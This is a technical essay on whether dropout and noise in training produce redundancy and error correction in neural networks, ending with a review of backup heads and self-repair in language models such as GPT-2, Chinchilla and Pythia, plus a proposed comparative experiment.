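The penalty may matter less in large networks. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, studied a single hidden layer of growing width $n$, in which each neuron supplies about $1/n$ of the output. The variance then also shrinks like $1/n$, as the formula for equal shares predicts. The penalty survives in the limit only if dropout is so severe that the number of neurons active at each step stays fixed as $n$ grows. Stable training then requires a learning rate of order $1/n$, which Chizat and colleagues consider impractical.

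At larger learning rates, dropout provably becomes equivalent to a simpler procedure, which computes the output and the updates with every neuron present and then applies the updates to a random selection of neurons. Under this procedure, no neuron ever has to work while another is missing. With 4,000 neurons, it did almost as well as dropout at telling apart two classes of handwritten digits. Some of the benefit of dropout in wide networks may therefore be unrelated to fault tolerance.

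In this scaling, a wide network's output is spread across many neurons from the start, so the network already tolerates losing some of them and dropout can improve little. The limit applies to neurons, and a layer may have thousands of them. A layer of GPT-2 small has only twelve attention heads, so randomly removing whole heads would still cause large fluctuations. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and squared error, so how far it carries over to transformers is an open question.

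### Noise in the weights

Weight perturbation need not favour sharing at all, as a toy calculation can show. Take a linear network with an input of 1 and $k$ hidden units, where unit $i$ has an incoming weight $w_i$ and an outgoing weight $v_i$. The output is the sum of the products $v_i w_i$, which has to equal $c$. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight gives the output a variance of

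$$\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v_i^2 + w_i^2) + k\sigma^4$$

The last term depends only on the size of the network, so training can reduce only the first. Because $v_i^2 + w_i^2$ is never less than $2|v_i w_i|$, the first term cannot fall below $2\sigma^2|c|$. It reaches this minimum whenever each unit's two weights are equal in size and no unit's contribution cancels another's. The minimum is the same whether one unit does all the work or a hundred share it. Sharing the work adds noisy paths, but each path multiplies the noise by smaller weights, and the two effects cancel exactly.

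The result depends on the noise having a fixed size. If each weight instead fluctuates by a fixed percentage of its own value, the variance falls with the number of units, just as under dropout. For $c = 1$, and leaving out the constant term $k\sigma^4$, the variances are:

| Units sharing the work | Dropout, $q = 0.9$ | Weight noise of fixed size, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Weight noise of 10% of each weight |
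|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 0.0201 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

Deleting weights at random, as McCourt and colleagues did with their language models, resembles adding noise proportional to weight size, because deleting a larger weight removes more. In some constructed cases, copying a unit increases the noise. If every active unit outputs exactly 1 and the noise affects only the outgoing weights, each unit adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance however small its weight is, so ten copies produce ten times the variance of one. "Training with weight noise" is therefore too vague a description to support a prediction about redundancy.

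The calculation also bears on flat minima, solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. For small Gaussian noise, the average loss exceeds the undisturbed loss by $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the loss's curvatures in all weight directions. Weight perturbation therefore favours flat minima. In the toy network, with a loss of half the squared error and a perfect fit, the sum of the curvatures is $\sum(v_i^2 + w_i^2)$, the same quantity as before. A solution that uses one unit can be exactly as flat as one that uses a hundred, so flatness by itself is poor evidence of redundancy.

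Zhang and Xu found that dropout led to flatter minima in four kinds of nonlinear network, including a transformer. They also proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a perfect fit, moving downhill on the dropout penalty initially reduces the total curvature. Neither result implies that a flat solution must contain aligned neurons. Their experiments did not include Gaussian weight noise, and it is unclear whether such noise is also neutral in a nonlinear network. My toy network leaves out the thresholds and interactions between layers that would let a real network correct errors instead of averaging them.

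### Error correction as a kind of simplicity

A different argument concerns which solutions are most probable when many fit the data equally well. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings and updates it on the data. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the updated distribution behaves for models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can produce the same predictions.

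The central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The parameters around a perfect solution with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a volume that shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. If changing a single parameter by $w$ adds a loss of $w^2$, the region has a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If it adds $w^4$, the region is wider and $\lambda = 1/4$. When solutions fit $n$ data points equally well, Bayesian inference gives the neighbourhood of each a probability roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. With 10,000 data points, a solution whose $\lambda$ is lower by 1/4 is about ten times as probable.

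Murfet and Troiani (2026) applied this to computer programs in *Programs as Singularities*. In their model, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) reads a program's code from a tape, and each read returns the wrong symbol with a small probability $w$. Ordinary programs are the points where all these probabilities are zero. The excess loss behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong output.

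Suppose that a program reads some symbol once and a misreading ruins the output. The excess loss is then $w^2$ and the symbol adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the program reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote that cannot itself fail, the output is wrong with a probability of about $3w^2$. The excess loss is about $9w^4$ and $\lambda$ falls to 1/4. In general, if there are $d$ possible kinds of misreading and the program still gives the right output after any $C$ misreadings, then

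$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}$$

Murfet had argued informally in *Simple versus Short* that Bayesian inference may favour a program that corrects errors over one that doesn't, even when the two are equally long and equally accurate. Simplicity in this sense includes robustness as well as brevity.

The bound applies only to a set of errors chosen in advance. If the machine could also misread the instruction that writes the final answer, no later step could correct the mistake. Murfet and Troiani therefore make no claim about the full space of errors, and they note that a voting scheme may help only when something protects the voter.

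The bound also counts an error as corrected if it does no harm for any reason. The worked example is a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. When it runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, 24 of the 30 possible kinds of error never change the answer on their own. Many of these are harmless because the machine never uses the affected instruction, for instance because it never starts on a blank square. Restricted to those 24 kinds of error, the learning coefficient is at most 6 instead of 12, but much of that reduction comes from unused instructions rather than redundancy.

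Storing spare copies can make a program less probable. Suppose that a program stores a symbol in three separate places, with error probabilities $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and takes a perfect majority vote. The output is wrong with a probability of about $w_1w_2 + w_1w_3 + w_2w_3$, and working out the volume gives $\lambda = 3/4$. A program that uses only one of the three places has $\lambda = 1/2$, and is therefore more probable. With five copies, $\lambda$ rises to 5/6. Voting is still more probable than a program that needs all three symbols to be right, for which $\lambda$ is 3/2, but the argument gives no reason to store duplicates of something that a program could store once.

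Reading the same symbol several times avoids this drawback, so Murfet's suggestion of running a program repeatedly and taking a vote is attractive. Repeated reading works because the error in each reading is independent of the others. In a neural network, a perturbed weight keeps its wrong value for the whole calculation, so using it three times would repeat the same error. An attention head that backs up another has its own weights, so it is more like the stored copies than like repeated readings.

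Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference compares whole regions of parameters by their volume and fit, and the formula describes what happens as the data grow without limit. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the most probable region. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet says the relation between the two is not understood and leaves open whether neural network training favours error correction, though he suggests backup heads as a possible example. The argument makes it plausible that training could favour robustness without explicit noise, but it is not yet enough to predict that a language model will contain backup heads.

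### Interference as internal noise

Superposition creates noise in networks even without dropout, because overlapping features interfere with one another. As a rough estimate, suppose the features are random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, and $z$ of them are present with a strength of 1. A component that measures an absent feature will then read a value with a mean of zero and a variance of about $z/d$.

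With 1,000 dimensions and 10 features present, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.1, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 will almost never fire for an absent feature. With 100 features present, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the neuron fires for an absent feature about 6% of the time. If the layer represents 10,000 features, this produces hundreds of false detections, each of which adds interference to the next layer. A deep network would therefore benefit from cleaning up its signals between layers, even if training never injected noise.

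Copying features is a poor way to make them easier to read. Suppose the network writes every feature along $k$ random directions instead of one and averages the $k$ readings. Averaging divides the noise variance by $k$, but $k$ times as many active directions now interfere, so the variance is still $z/d$. Copying only one important feature does make it easier to read, but it makes the others harder to read, and writing that feature more strongly along a single direction would achieve the same thing.

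Interference also breaks voting's assumption that copies fail independently. It depends on the input, and components that read the same direction in the residual stream at the same point receive the same interference, so three copies of a head would tend to make the same mistake. Trained networks can arrange their features better than at random, so the real numbers may be more favourable, but the improvement would again come from arrangement rather than duplication.

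Interference favours thresholds, which serve the same purpose as the restoring stages in von Neumann's construction. Like the rounding described earlier, thresholds suit features that are either present or absent. They could also make a network tolerate some ablations, if removing a component shifts later inputs by no more than interference usually does. Removing a component that makes a large contribution would shift them by more than that, so the network would tolerate this only if something else replaced the contribution.

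### What a dormant backup would need

The dropout calculation favours components that share the work while all of them are active. A unit that contributes nothing in the intact network takes no load off the others, so it does not reduce the variance. Mianjy and colleagues, like Zhang and Xu, analyse dropout in a single layer, where units operate in parallel and none can respond to the loss of another, so their results could not have revealed dormant backups in any case.

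A backup in a later layer could be very effective. Suppose dropout removes a whole component A on 10% of training steps, and a later component B supplies the full contribution of 1 whenever A is missing. If dropout also removes B independently on 10% of steps, the output fails only when both are missing, which happens on 1% of steps. The average squared error is then 0.01, compared with 0.056 for two components that share the work equally. Matching this pair would take about ten components sharing the work equally.

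B's function is harder to implement than a sharer's, though. B must come after A, read A's output, and distinguish A being missing from A being inactive because the task hasn't arisen. Otherwise it would switch on whenever the task is absent. B therefore needs its own way of detecting the task, which may be most of what A does, and a nonlinear response that keeps it inactive while A is working. All of this uses weights that could serve another purpose.

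Training must also include cases where B is useful, and ordinary dropout rarely creates them. If A's output passes through 64 activations and each drops out independently 10% of the time, the chance of losing all of them at once is one in $10^{64}$. Typically about six drop out, and the rest still carry most of the signal. For B to learn its role, training would have to remove all of A at once, or the data would have to include enough inputs on which A fails without dropout.

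## Experiments that add noise or dropout during training

The clearest case of noise producing error correction comes from simulated evolution. In their 2023 experiments, McCourt and colleagues used Boolean networks of eight nodes, each holding one bit. At every time step, each node updates its bit by looking up the bits of a few other nodes in a table. To test a network on the function AND, they set two nodes to the input values and the other six to 0, ran the network for several steps and read the answer from an output node. On every step but the last, each bit flipped with a probability of about 1%. They read the output at slightly different times in different runs, so the network also had to hold its answer while bits kept flipping.

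Each population began with random tables and connections, and the networks that made the fewest errors left mutated offspring. McCourt and colleagues ran 150 populations on AND and XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) and included all of them in the results. More than 80% of the resulting networks gave wrong answers less often than a single node flipped, and the median error rate was nearly ten times lower than the flip rate. A typical network settled into one of two eight-bit patterns, one for each answer, which differed in all or nearly all of their bits. In the AND network that the paper describes in detail, a stray flip disappeared within a step or two.

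This result depends on the noise-free last step, which serves as a perfect decoder. If the output node also flipped 1% of the time, it would be wrong at least 1% of the time. The codes are unlikely to have arisen by chance, because each search examined only about $10^8$ of roughly $10^{40}$ possible networks.

McCourt and colleagues attribute the success to the codes' effect on mutations. They call a mutation lethal if it stops a network from computing AND perfectly in the absence of noise. Most mutations were lethal to networks without an error-correcting code, but only a small percentage were lethal to networks with one. A network with a code survived three successive changes to its tables as often as a network without one survived a single change. Lineages with a code could therefore go through more mutations and find better codes, while noise supplied the initial pressure to have one.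 This matters for ablation because the codes evolved to deal with momentary flips but also protected the networks against permanent changes to their tables and wiring.

The mutation experiment compares networks with and without codes, whereas the paper's direct comparison of evolution with and without noise, all else being equal, concerns modularity. When the task was to compute two separate ANDs, networks evolved under noise split into two disconnected halves, while those evolved without it had no obvious structure. When McCourt and colleagues further evolved networks that already computed a six-bit function, this time under noise, many of the nodes disappeared, probably because every extra node is another place for an error to start. So noise can favour a code among the nodes that remain and still make the network smaller.

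None of this work used gradient descent. The explanation relies on mutations that can destroy a network in one step, whereas gradient descent adjusts continuous weights a little at a time and can recover from a step that raises the loss. The evolved networks also had eight bits to store a one-bit answer, far more spare room than the crowded layers of a language model have.

### Neural networks trained with faults

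Long before dropout became standard, engineers deliberately damaged neural networks during training because they hoped to run them on unreliable hardware. Judd and Munro also gave an argument from coding theory. Hidden layers trained without faults can learn fully compressed codes, which have no redundancy, so making units misfire during training might push the network towards a more robust code.

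According to Jim, Horne and Giles, Séquin and Clay found in 1990 that randomly disabling hidden units during training made networks more tolerant of losing units later. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* confirmed that intermittent random faults in training can greatly increase tolerance. It also found that networks are not inherently tolerant of losing units, and that their tolerance depends on the training algorithm and even the initial weights. In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards studied the effect of adding noise to the weights. They derived the penalty that this noise adds to the loss, predicted from it that fault tolerance would improve, and supported the prediction with simulations on two classification problems.

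This work leaves little doubt that training with faults helps a network survive similar faults, but it is less informative about how. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, attribute the benefit to information being spread more evenly among the weights, which would make each weight less critical without creating a spare for any of them. They also distinguish fault tolerance, in which the system continues to work properly, from graceful degradation, in which performance falls gradually but remains acceptable. An even distribution leads more readily to graceful degradation than to fault tolerance.

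A later experiment tested whether dropout protects a network only against as much damage as it experienced in training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reasoned that a network could become robust to dropout by copying information to other units, but that training would not push it to make more copies than the dropout rate required. They trained networks with two hidden layers on images of handwritten digits, some with correct labels and some with shuffled labels that could only be memorised, at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They then ablated more and more units.

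With either kind of label, ablating units up to the training dropout rate had little effect on training accuracy. Beyond that point, the memorising networks soon began to fail, which fits the idea of a minimum number of copies. The networks with correct labels kept working well past it, and did so about equally at all three dropout rates. Most of their robustness therefore seems to have had another source, perhaps that the digits were an easy task for networks of that size. (None of the networks in this comparison had a dropout rate of zero, so it can't show how much the first 10% contributed.)

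Morcos and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation than those trained without it. Batch normalisation rescales a unit's activations using their average and spread over the current batch of examples. This introduces some noise because the statistics depend on which examples share a batch, but it removes no units. Robustness to ablation is therefore weak evidence that a network was trained with units removed.

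### Fewer features or more copies?

Several researchers have tried to measure redundancy from activations. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, start from an argument about capacity. In a network with no redundancy, each layer with dropout rate $D$ loses a share $D$ of the signal it receives, so only $(1-D)^N$ of the signal survives $N$ layers. If the signal were carried in an error-correcting code that each layer restored, a share of $1-D$ could survive all $N$ layers. For ten layers with 20% dropout, that is 80% instead of 11%.

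Marshall and Kirchner trained a network to reconstruct images at dropout rates from 0 to 80% and examined how its activations varied. The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix measure the amount of variation along each independent direction. Higher dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall off more steeply, so the variation was concentrated in fewer directions. In later layers, the eigenvalues also began to resemble a step, staying large for some directions and then dropping quickly. Marshall and Kirchner interpret the step as a sign of an error-correcting code, although the drop was more gradual than a simple linear code would produce.

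However, eigenvalues cannot show whether neurons are copies of one another. Suppose that a layer has 100 neurons and carries ten independent signals. If each signal appears in ten identical neurons with a variance of 1, the covariance matrix has ten eigenvalues of 10 and ninety of 0. The eigenvalues are the same if each signal appears in only one neuron with a variance of 10 and the other ninety neurons are silent. Deleting an active neuron does little damage in the first case but destroys a signal in the second. A steep spectrum may also mean that the network represents less information.

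The same ambiguity affects experiments on superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

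Four equally active features give $F = 4$, but if one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2.

The networks had between 16 and 128 hidden neurons, and their task consisted of three parity problems of four bits each. Parity suits this experiment because it is the function with the greatest theoretical need for redundancy. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%, and most sharply in the narrowest networks. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout made each feature occupy several neurons, which left room for fewer features. They did not directly measure whether features were copied across neurons. Accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have learned less.

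*Superposition and Dropout*, a blog post about even smaller networks, includes a control for that possibility. The networks pass a set of artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. Without dropout, a layer of two neurons represented five sparse features as the corners of a pentagon. It never represented all five with dropout, and at most, features shared a line in pairs, pointing in opposite directions. Reconstruction was worse with dropout, but a network trained without dropout and stopped at the same level of performance still had much more superposition, so the effect did not come from poor performance alone. However, dropout slightly increased superposition when features were often present and differed in importance.

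The arrangement of the remaining features counts against the copying explanation. Under dropout, each feature lined up with a single neuron in the two-neuron layer, so deleting that neuron would remove the feature entirely. Dropout therefore reduced superposition here without making spare copies of any feature. But the layer had no neurons to spare, and the analysis of linear networks in the previous section suggests that dropout produces copies only if there are more units than directions to represent. Bereska and colleagues' explanation could still be right in a wider network.

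Comparing neurons with one another gives more direct evidence. *RED* (2021) presents a method for compressing image classifiers, partly by merging duplicate neurons. As a check, the experimenters retrained a 56-layer classifier with different dropout rates on its last layer, ten times for each rate. Merging removed considerably more of the network with dropout, although the amount varied a lot between runs. They had expected dropout to reduce duplication, because it is supposed to make neurons less dependent on one another. The result agrees with Zhang and Xu's finding that neurons align under dropout.

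In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) studied how spare units accumulate as networks grow. They distinguished prunable units, which can be deleted with little change to the output, from redundant units, whose activations are linear combinations of those of other units in the layer. They trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. In one set, they compared training with dropout, with other common forms of regularisation, with all of them together and with none. In every case, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 2.7 to 2.9 and the number of redundant units by 2.2 to 2.4, so both grew faster than the width.

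The scale of the initial weights had a more visible influence. Networks with smaller initial weights tended to develop more prunable units, while those with larger initial weights tended to develop more redundant units. These comparisons look at how the number of spare units grows with width, so they don't rule out an effect of dropout at any given width. But they show that a large network can acquire many spare units without deliberate noise.

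### Robustness without copies, and copies without robustness

Casper and colleagues' two kinds of unit can occur separately. In a small example based on one of their constructions, two identical units both have an activation of 1. The next layer multiplies the first by 5.5 and the second by −4.5, then adds the results to give an output of 1. One of the units is redundant because it copies the other, but deleting the second changes the output to 5.5. Copies therefore offer protection only if a later layer uses them in the right way.

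The reverse case is a network that withstands damage although no component duplicates another. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, separate the two properties with a pair of measures. Let $I(X_i;Y)$ be the information that neuron $i$ alone gives about the answer $Y$, and let $I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})$ be what it adds once all the other neurons are known. Each measure adds up one of these quantities over the layer and divides by the information that the whole layer gives:

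$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

The degree of redundancy, $\bar r$, is roughly the number of neurons that each supply the information on their own. The degree of vulnerability, $\bar v$, is roughly the number whose loss would destroy it. Some simple cases, all without noise, show how they differ:

| Where the answer is | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ |
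|---|---|---|
| In one neuron, with the rest idle | 1 | 1 |
| In three identical neurons | 3 | 0 |
| In the XOR of two neurons | 0 | 2 |
| In one bit of a Hamming code | 1 | 0 |

A Hamming code like the one in the last row stores four bits and three check bits, each the parity of some of the four. Only one position holds the answer directly, so by this measure there is no duplication, but if that position is lost, the others still determine its value.

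Gutknecht and colleagues trained digit classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons each, in which every neuron could take eight levels. In some networks, they silenced one randomly chosen neuron in a particular layer on every training pass. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and hardly changed the network's accuracy. In the first of the three layers, the degree of redundancy rose, but only moderately. After training, deleting a neuron from a layer trained this way reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in networks trained normally.

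The layer had more than enough capacity for such a code. Five neurons with eight levels each can store up to 15 bits and four can store up to 12, while identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. Any four of the neurons were enough, so by the broad definition of redundancy the layer had one more neuron than it needed.

Low vulnerability means that the remaining neurons still contain the information, but later layers may be unable to use it. In the normally trained networks, a neuron's share of the vulnerability predicted fairly well how much damage deleting it would cause (rank correlation 0.72). With dropout, the later layers had been trained on the same damage that the test applied.

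In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) did find that dropout increases measured redundancy. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on two tasks, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The COPY task repeats one of two input bits and ignores the other, while XOR needs both. For each pair of neurons, they measured how much information each neuron carried about the next layer. They counted the smaller amount as redundant and divided it by the information the pair carried together. Dropout increased this proportion significantly in both tasks.

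The measure compares amounts of information without regard to content. If two neurons each hold a different random bit and the next layer contains both, the formula counts one bit as redundant because each neuron gives one bit about the next layer, even though the neurons share no information. This would make the increase in redundancy hard to interpret without the ablations that Proca and colleagues also ran. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone, even when the experimenters first removed the neurons that carried the most information jointly with others. In XOR networks, removing those neurons quickly ruined performance despite the dropout. Dropout evidently protected the copying of one bit better than the combining of two, and language-model circuits have to do both.

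### Language models with and without dropout

Many recent language models train without dropout because they see most of their text only once and have little opportunity to overfit. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this choice in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in both the attention and MLP layers, and gave some models dropout only for the first 35% of training. The models without any dropout had the lowest loss and did best on tests of grammar and question answering.

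Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, using two methods. MEND trains a small network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a change of weights, and it succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout. ReFT adjusts the model's internal vectors while it runs, without changing the weights, and it worked equally well in both models. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit to one copy leaves the others in place.

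Ease of editing is at best an indirect measure of redundancy. The test of MEND used rewordings of a fact that had not appeared among the training edits, and an incomplete edit would fail there if different copies handled different wordings. But a fact spread thinly over many weights would also be hard to change, even if there were no copies of it. The dropout models were also worse in general, so the difference in MEND's success may not come from how facts are stored. Better evidence of several independent copies would be that deleting one leaves the fact intact and deleting all of them removes it, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

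### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured self-repair in language models that differed only in their use of dropout, and there may be no published comparison that does. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, but determining whether dropout increases self-repair would require such a comparison.

The experiment would need at least three groups of models with the same architecture, trained on the same text in the same order. The first group would train without dropout, the second with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1, and the third with the whole output of randomly chosen attention heads removed, also at a rate of 0.1. Without the third group, if the first two gave similar results, researchers could not tell whether noise in general fails to produce backups or only noise that almost never removes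 an entire head.

Each group would need several models with different initial weights, because self-repair may vary between training runs. If the average share of an ablation's effect that the model repairs has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, then with five models in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 3 points. The experiment would probably miss a true difference of less than 6 points. Dropout also raises the loss, so the groups should be compared twice, once after equal amounts of training and once at checkpoints with equal loss.

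With dropout switched off, the researchers would ablate one head at a time on a large sample of ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda did this for Pythia-1B on a million tokens, using resample ablation. The share of the damage that later components repair is

$$1 - \frac{\text{change in score}}{\text{change in direct effect}}$$

For component A in the four-component network at the start, zero ablation gives $1 - 0.5/2$, or 75%. The ratio is unstable for many heads because their direct effect is close to zero on most tokens, so it would be better to sum both changes over many tokens before dividing. Comparisons should also be between heads in the same layer, because an early head has more components after it that could respond.

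The researchers could not tell from the share repaired what did the repairing. For each of the heads with the most self-repair, they would therefore find the later components that respond to its removal and ablate each one before and after removing the head, which separates backups from counterweights. They would also have to remove random groups of two, four or eight heads to detect copies that work in parallel under a vote.

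If training with missing heads causes models to develop backups, the third group should have the most self-repair, and it should come from components that matter more after the ablation. Ordinary dropout might then add little self-repair. If dropout only spreads work more evenly, as most of the theory predicts, removing any one head should harm the models trained with it less, but later components should not repair a larger share of the damage. If all three groups have similar amounts of self-repair, the cause must be something they share, such as the architecture or the training text.

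Researchers could use the models Liu and colleagues have released to compare self-repair with and without ordinary dropout at two sizes of Pythia. They would have to train from scratch only the models that lose whole heads during training.

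## Backup heads and compensation in trained language models

Wang and colleagues found the best-known case of compensation in a language model while checking whether their explanation of GPT-2 small's behavior was missing any parts. They had worked out how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task known as indirect object identification. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the repeated one on 99.3% of the sentences, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

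### The name movers and their backups

The circuit works in three stages. When the model reaches the second "John", one group of heads detects that the name has occurred before and records where. At the end of the sentence, a second group uses this record to steer later heads away from "John". The last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. Three heads do most of this copying. Two others, the negative name movers, also attend to the right name but lower its score.

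Most types of head in the circuit had several members, and Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any. To check, they mean-ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. The correct name's lead fell by only 5%, or about 0.2 logits.

They then measured every head's direct effect again and found different heads at the top of the list. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers" because they belonged to no other group and had an effect of more than 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

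In the intact model, the eight heads behaved differently from one another. Four already acted much like name movers, though more weakly. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. One attended more to the first mention of the repeated name and copied that name, which is the wrong answer. The last attended to the second mention of that name. Gong and colleagues found that in single ablations, all eight ranked low in importance until the name movers were removed.

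The backups produced only part of the recovery. After the name movers were removed, the negative heads lowered the correct name's score less, and one of them began to raise it slightly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and classes all seven heads that fitted its model of compensation on this task as counterweights. The circuit was still incomplete after the eight backups were added. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original lead.

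Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, but they mention in a footnote another reason heads might look redundant, even without noise. Gradient descent is unlikely to keep two modules that do exactly the same thing on all text, but two modules with different functions can easily overlap on one narrow task. For example, a head that tracks the subjects of clauses could be useful throughout ordinary text and happen to help with these templates. The varied behavior of the eight heads fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that they are spares. One could test the explanation by ablating the backup heads on ordinary text while leaving the name movers in place. If the backups have other functions, predictions should get worse.

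### Compensation without dropout

McGrath and colleagues could test the dropout explanation because their model was trained without dropout. The model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, was also trained without stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn. They replaced the ablated layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, averaging over these prompts because individual ones gave very different results. The score was the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

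For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect would be expected to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

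To measure compensation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. If $d_l$ is the direct effect of layer $l$ in the intact model and $d'_l$ is its direct effect after the ablation, then

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later attention layers}} (d'_l - d_l) + \sum_{\text{later MLP layers}} (d'_l - d_l)$$

For each ablated attention layer, they plotted this sum against the layer's own direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the share of the loss that later layers restore, and the closeness of the fit shows how predictable the response is. The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle attention layer added 2 logits, ablating it would typically lower the score by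 0.6, because later layers would restore the other 1.4.

The sum combines two kinds of response. Some later attention layers contribute more, which could be a sign of backups. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the model's top token, push it down less when that token has less support, so they are counterweights. Attention layers accounted for much of the response to early ablations, but the MLPs' share grew with depth, and at layer 23 it was nearly all of the response. The 92% figure therefore mostly measures how reliably the late MLPs reduce their suppression. The 70% figure also includes both kinds of response, so the attention layers alone restored less than that.

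When a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is ablated, it may replace only the earlier layer's contribution to the answer, and not any information the ablated layer may have supplied to other parts of the model. McGrath and colleagues leave this open, and also whether the same heads compensate on different prompts.

They write that their result disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that backups can form without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to those in GPT-2, since a model can acquire the same ability in more than one way.

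McGrath and colleagues also point out that the ability seems wasteful, because no layer ever fails when the model is in use. They suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, creating a "natural dropout" that rewards robustness. This would give the redundancy hypothesis another source of faults, but they offer it only as a conjecture. Supporting it would require evidence that components do sometimes break during training and that models compensate more afterwards.

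### Whether dropout adds to it

Informal tests on GPT-Neo, another model trained without dropout, suggested that compensation still occurs but is weaker. The prompts were ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, so the model could predict the second half using the first. Four heads in one layer attended to the right place. Ablating one of them made the predictions worse, while ablating the other three made them better. But once the first head was gone, ablating the other three made the predictions worse. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't affect one another, so the three must have produced the same outputs as before, and something later in the network must have used those outputs differently.

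These tests did not measure how much weaker the compensation was, and differences between models can be large for other reasons. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the name task in six Pythia models, which had all trained on the same text in the same order. They ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model, then measured how far the final score fell:

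| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in score | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and slightly more, while the two largest repaired about a third. In the smallest model, most of the repair came from counterweights, but in the next two, nearly all came from other attention heads. The largest model still had useful backups, since the score fell by a further 0.3 logits when Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 of its responding heads from changing their outputs.

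GPT-2 small has fewer parameters than any of these models, so if it turned out to compensate more, its size could be the reason rather than dropout. Factors other than size and dropout also matter, since McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, more than twice the figure for the second largest of these models, a Pythia model of similar size. The two experiments used different tasks, and one ablated heads while the other ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of individual heads across model sizes and families, so the open question is how much dropout adds.

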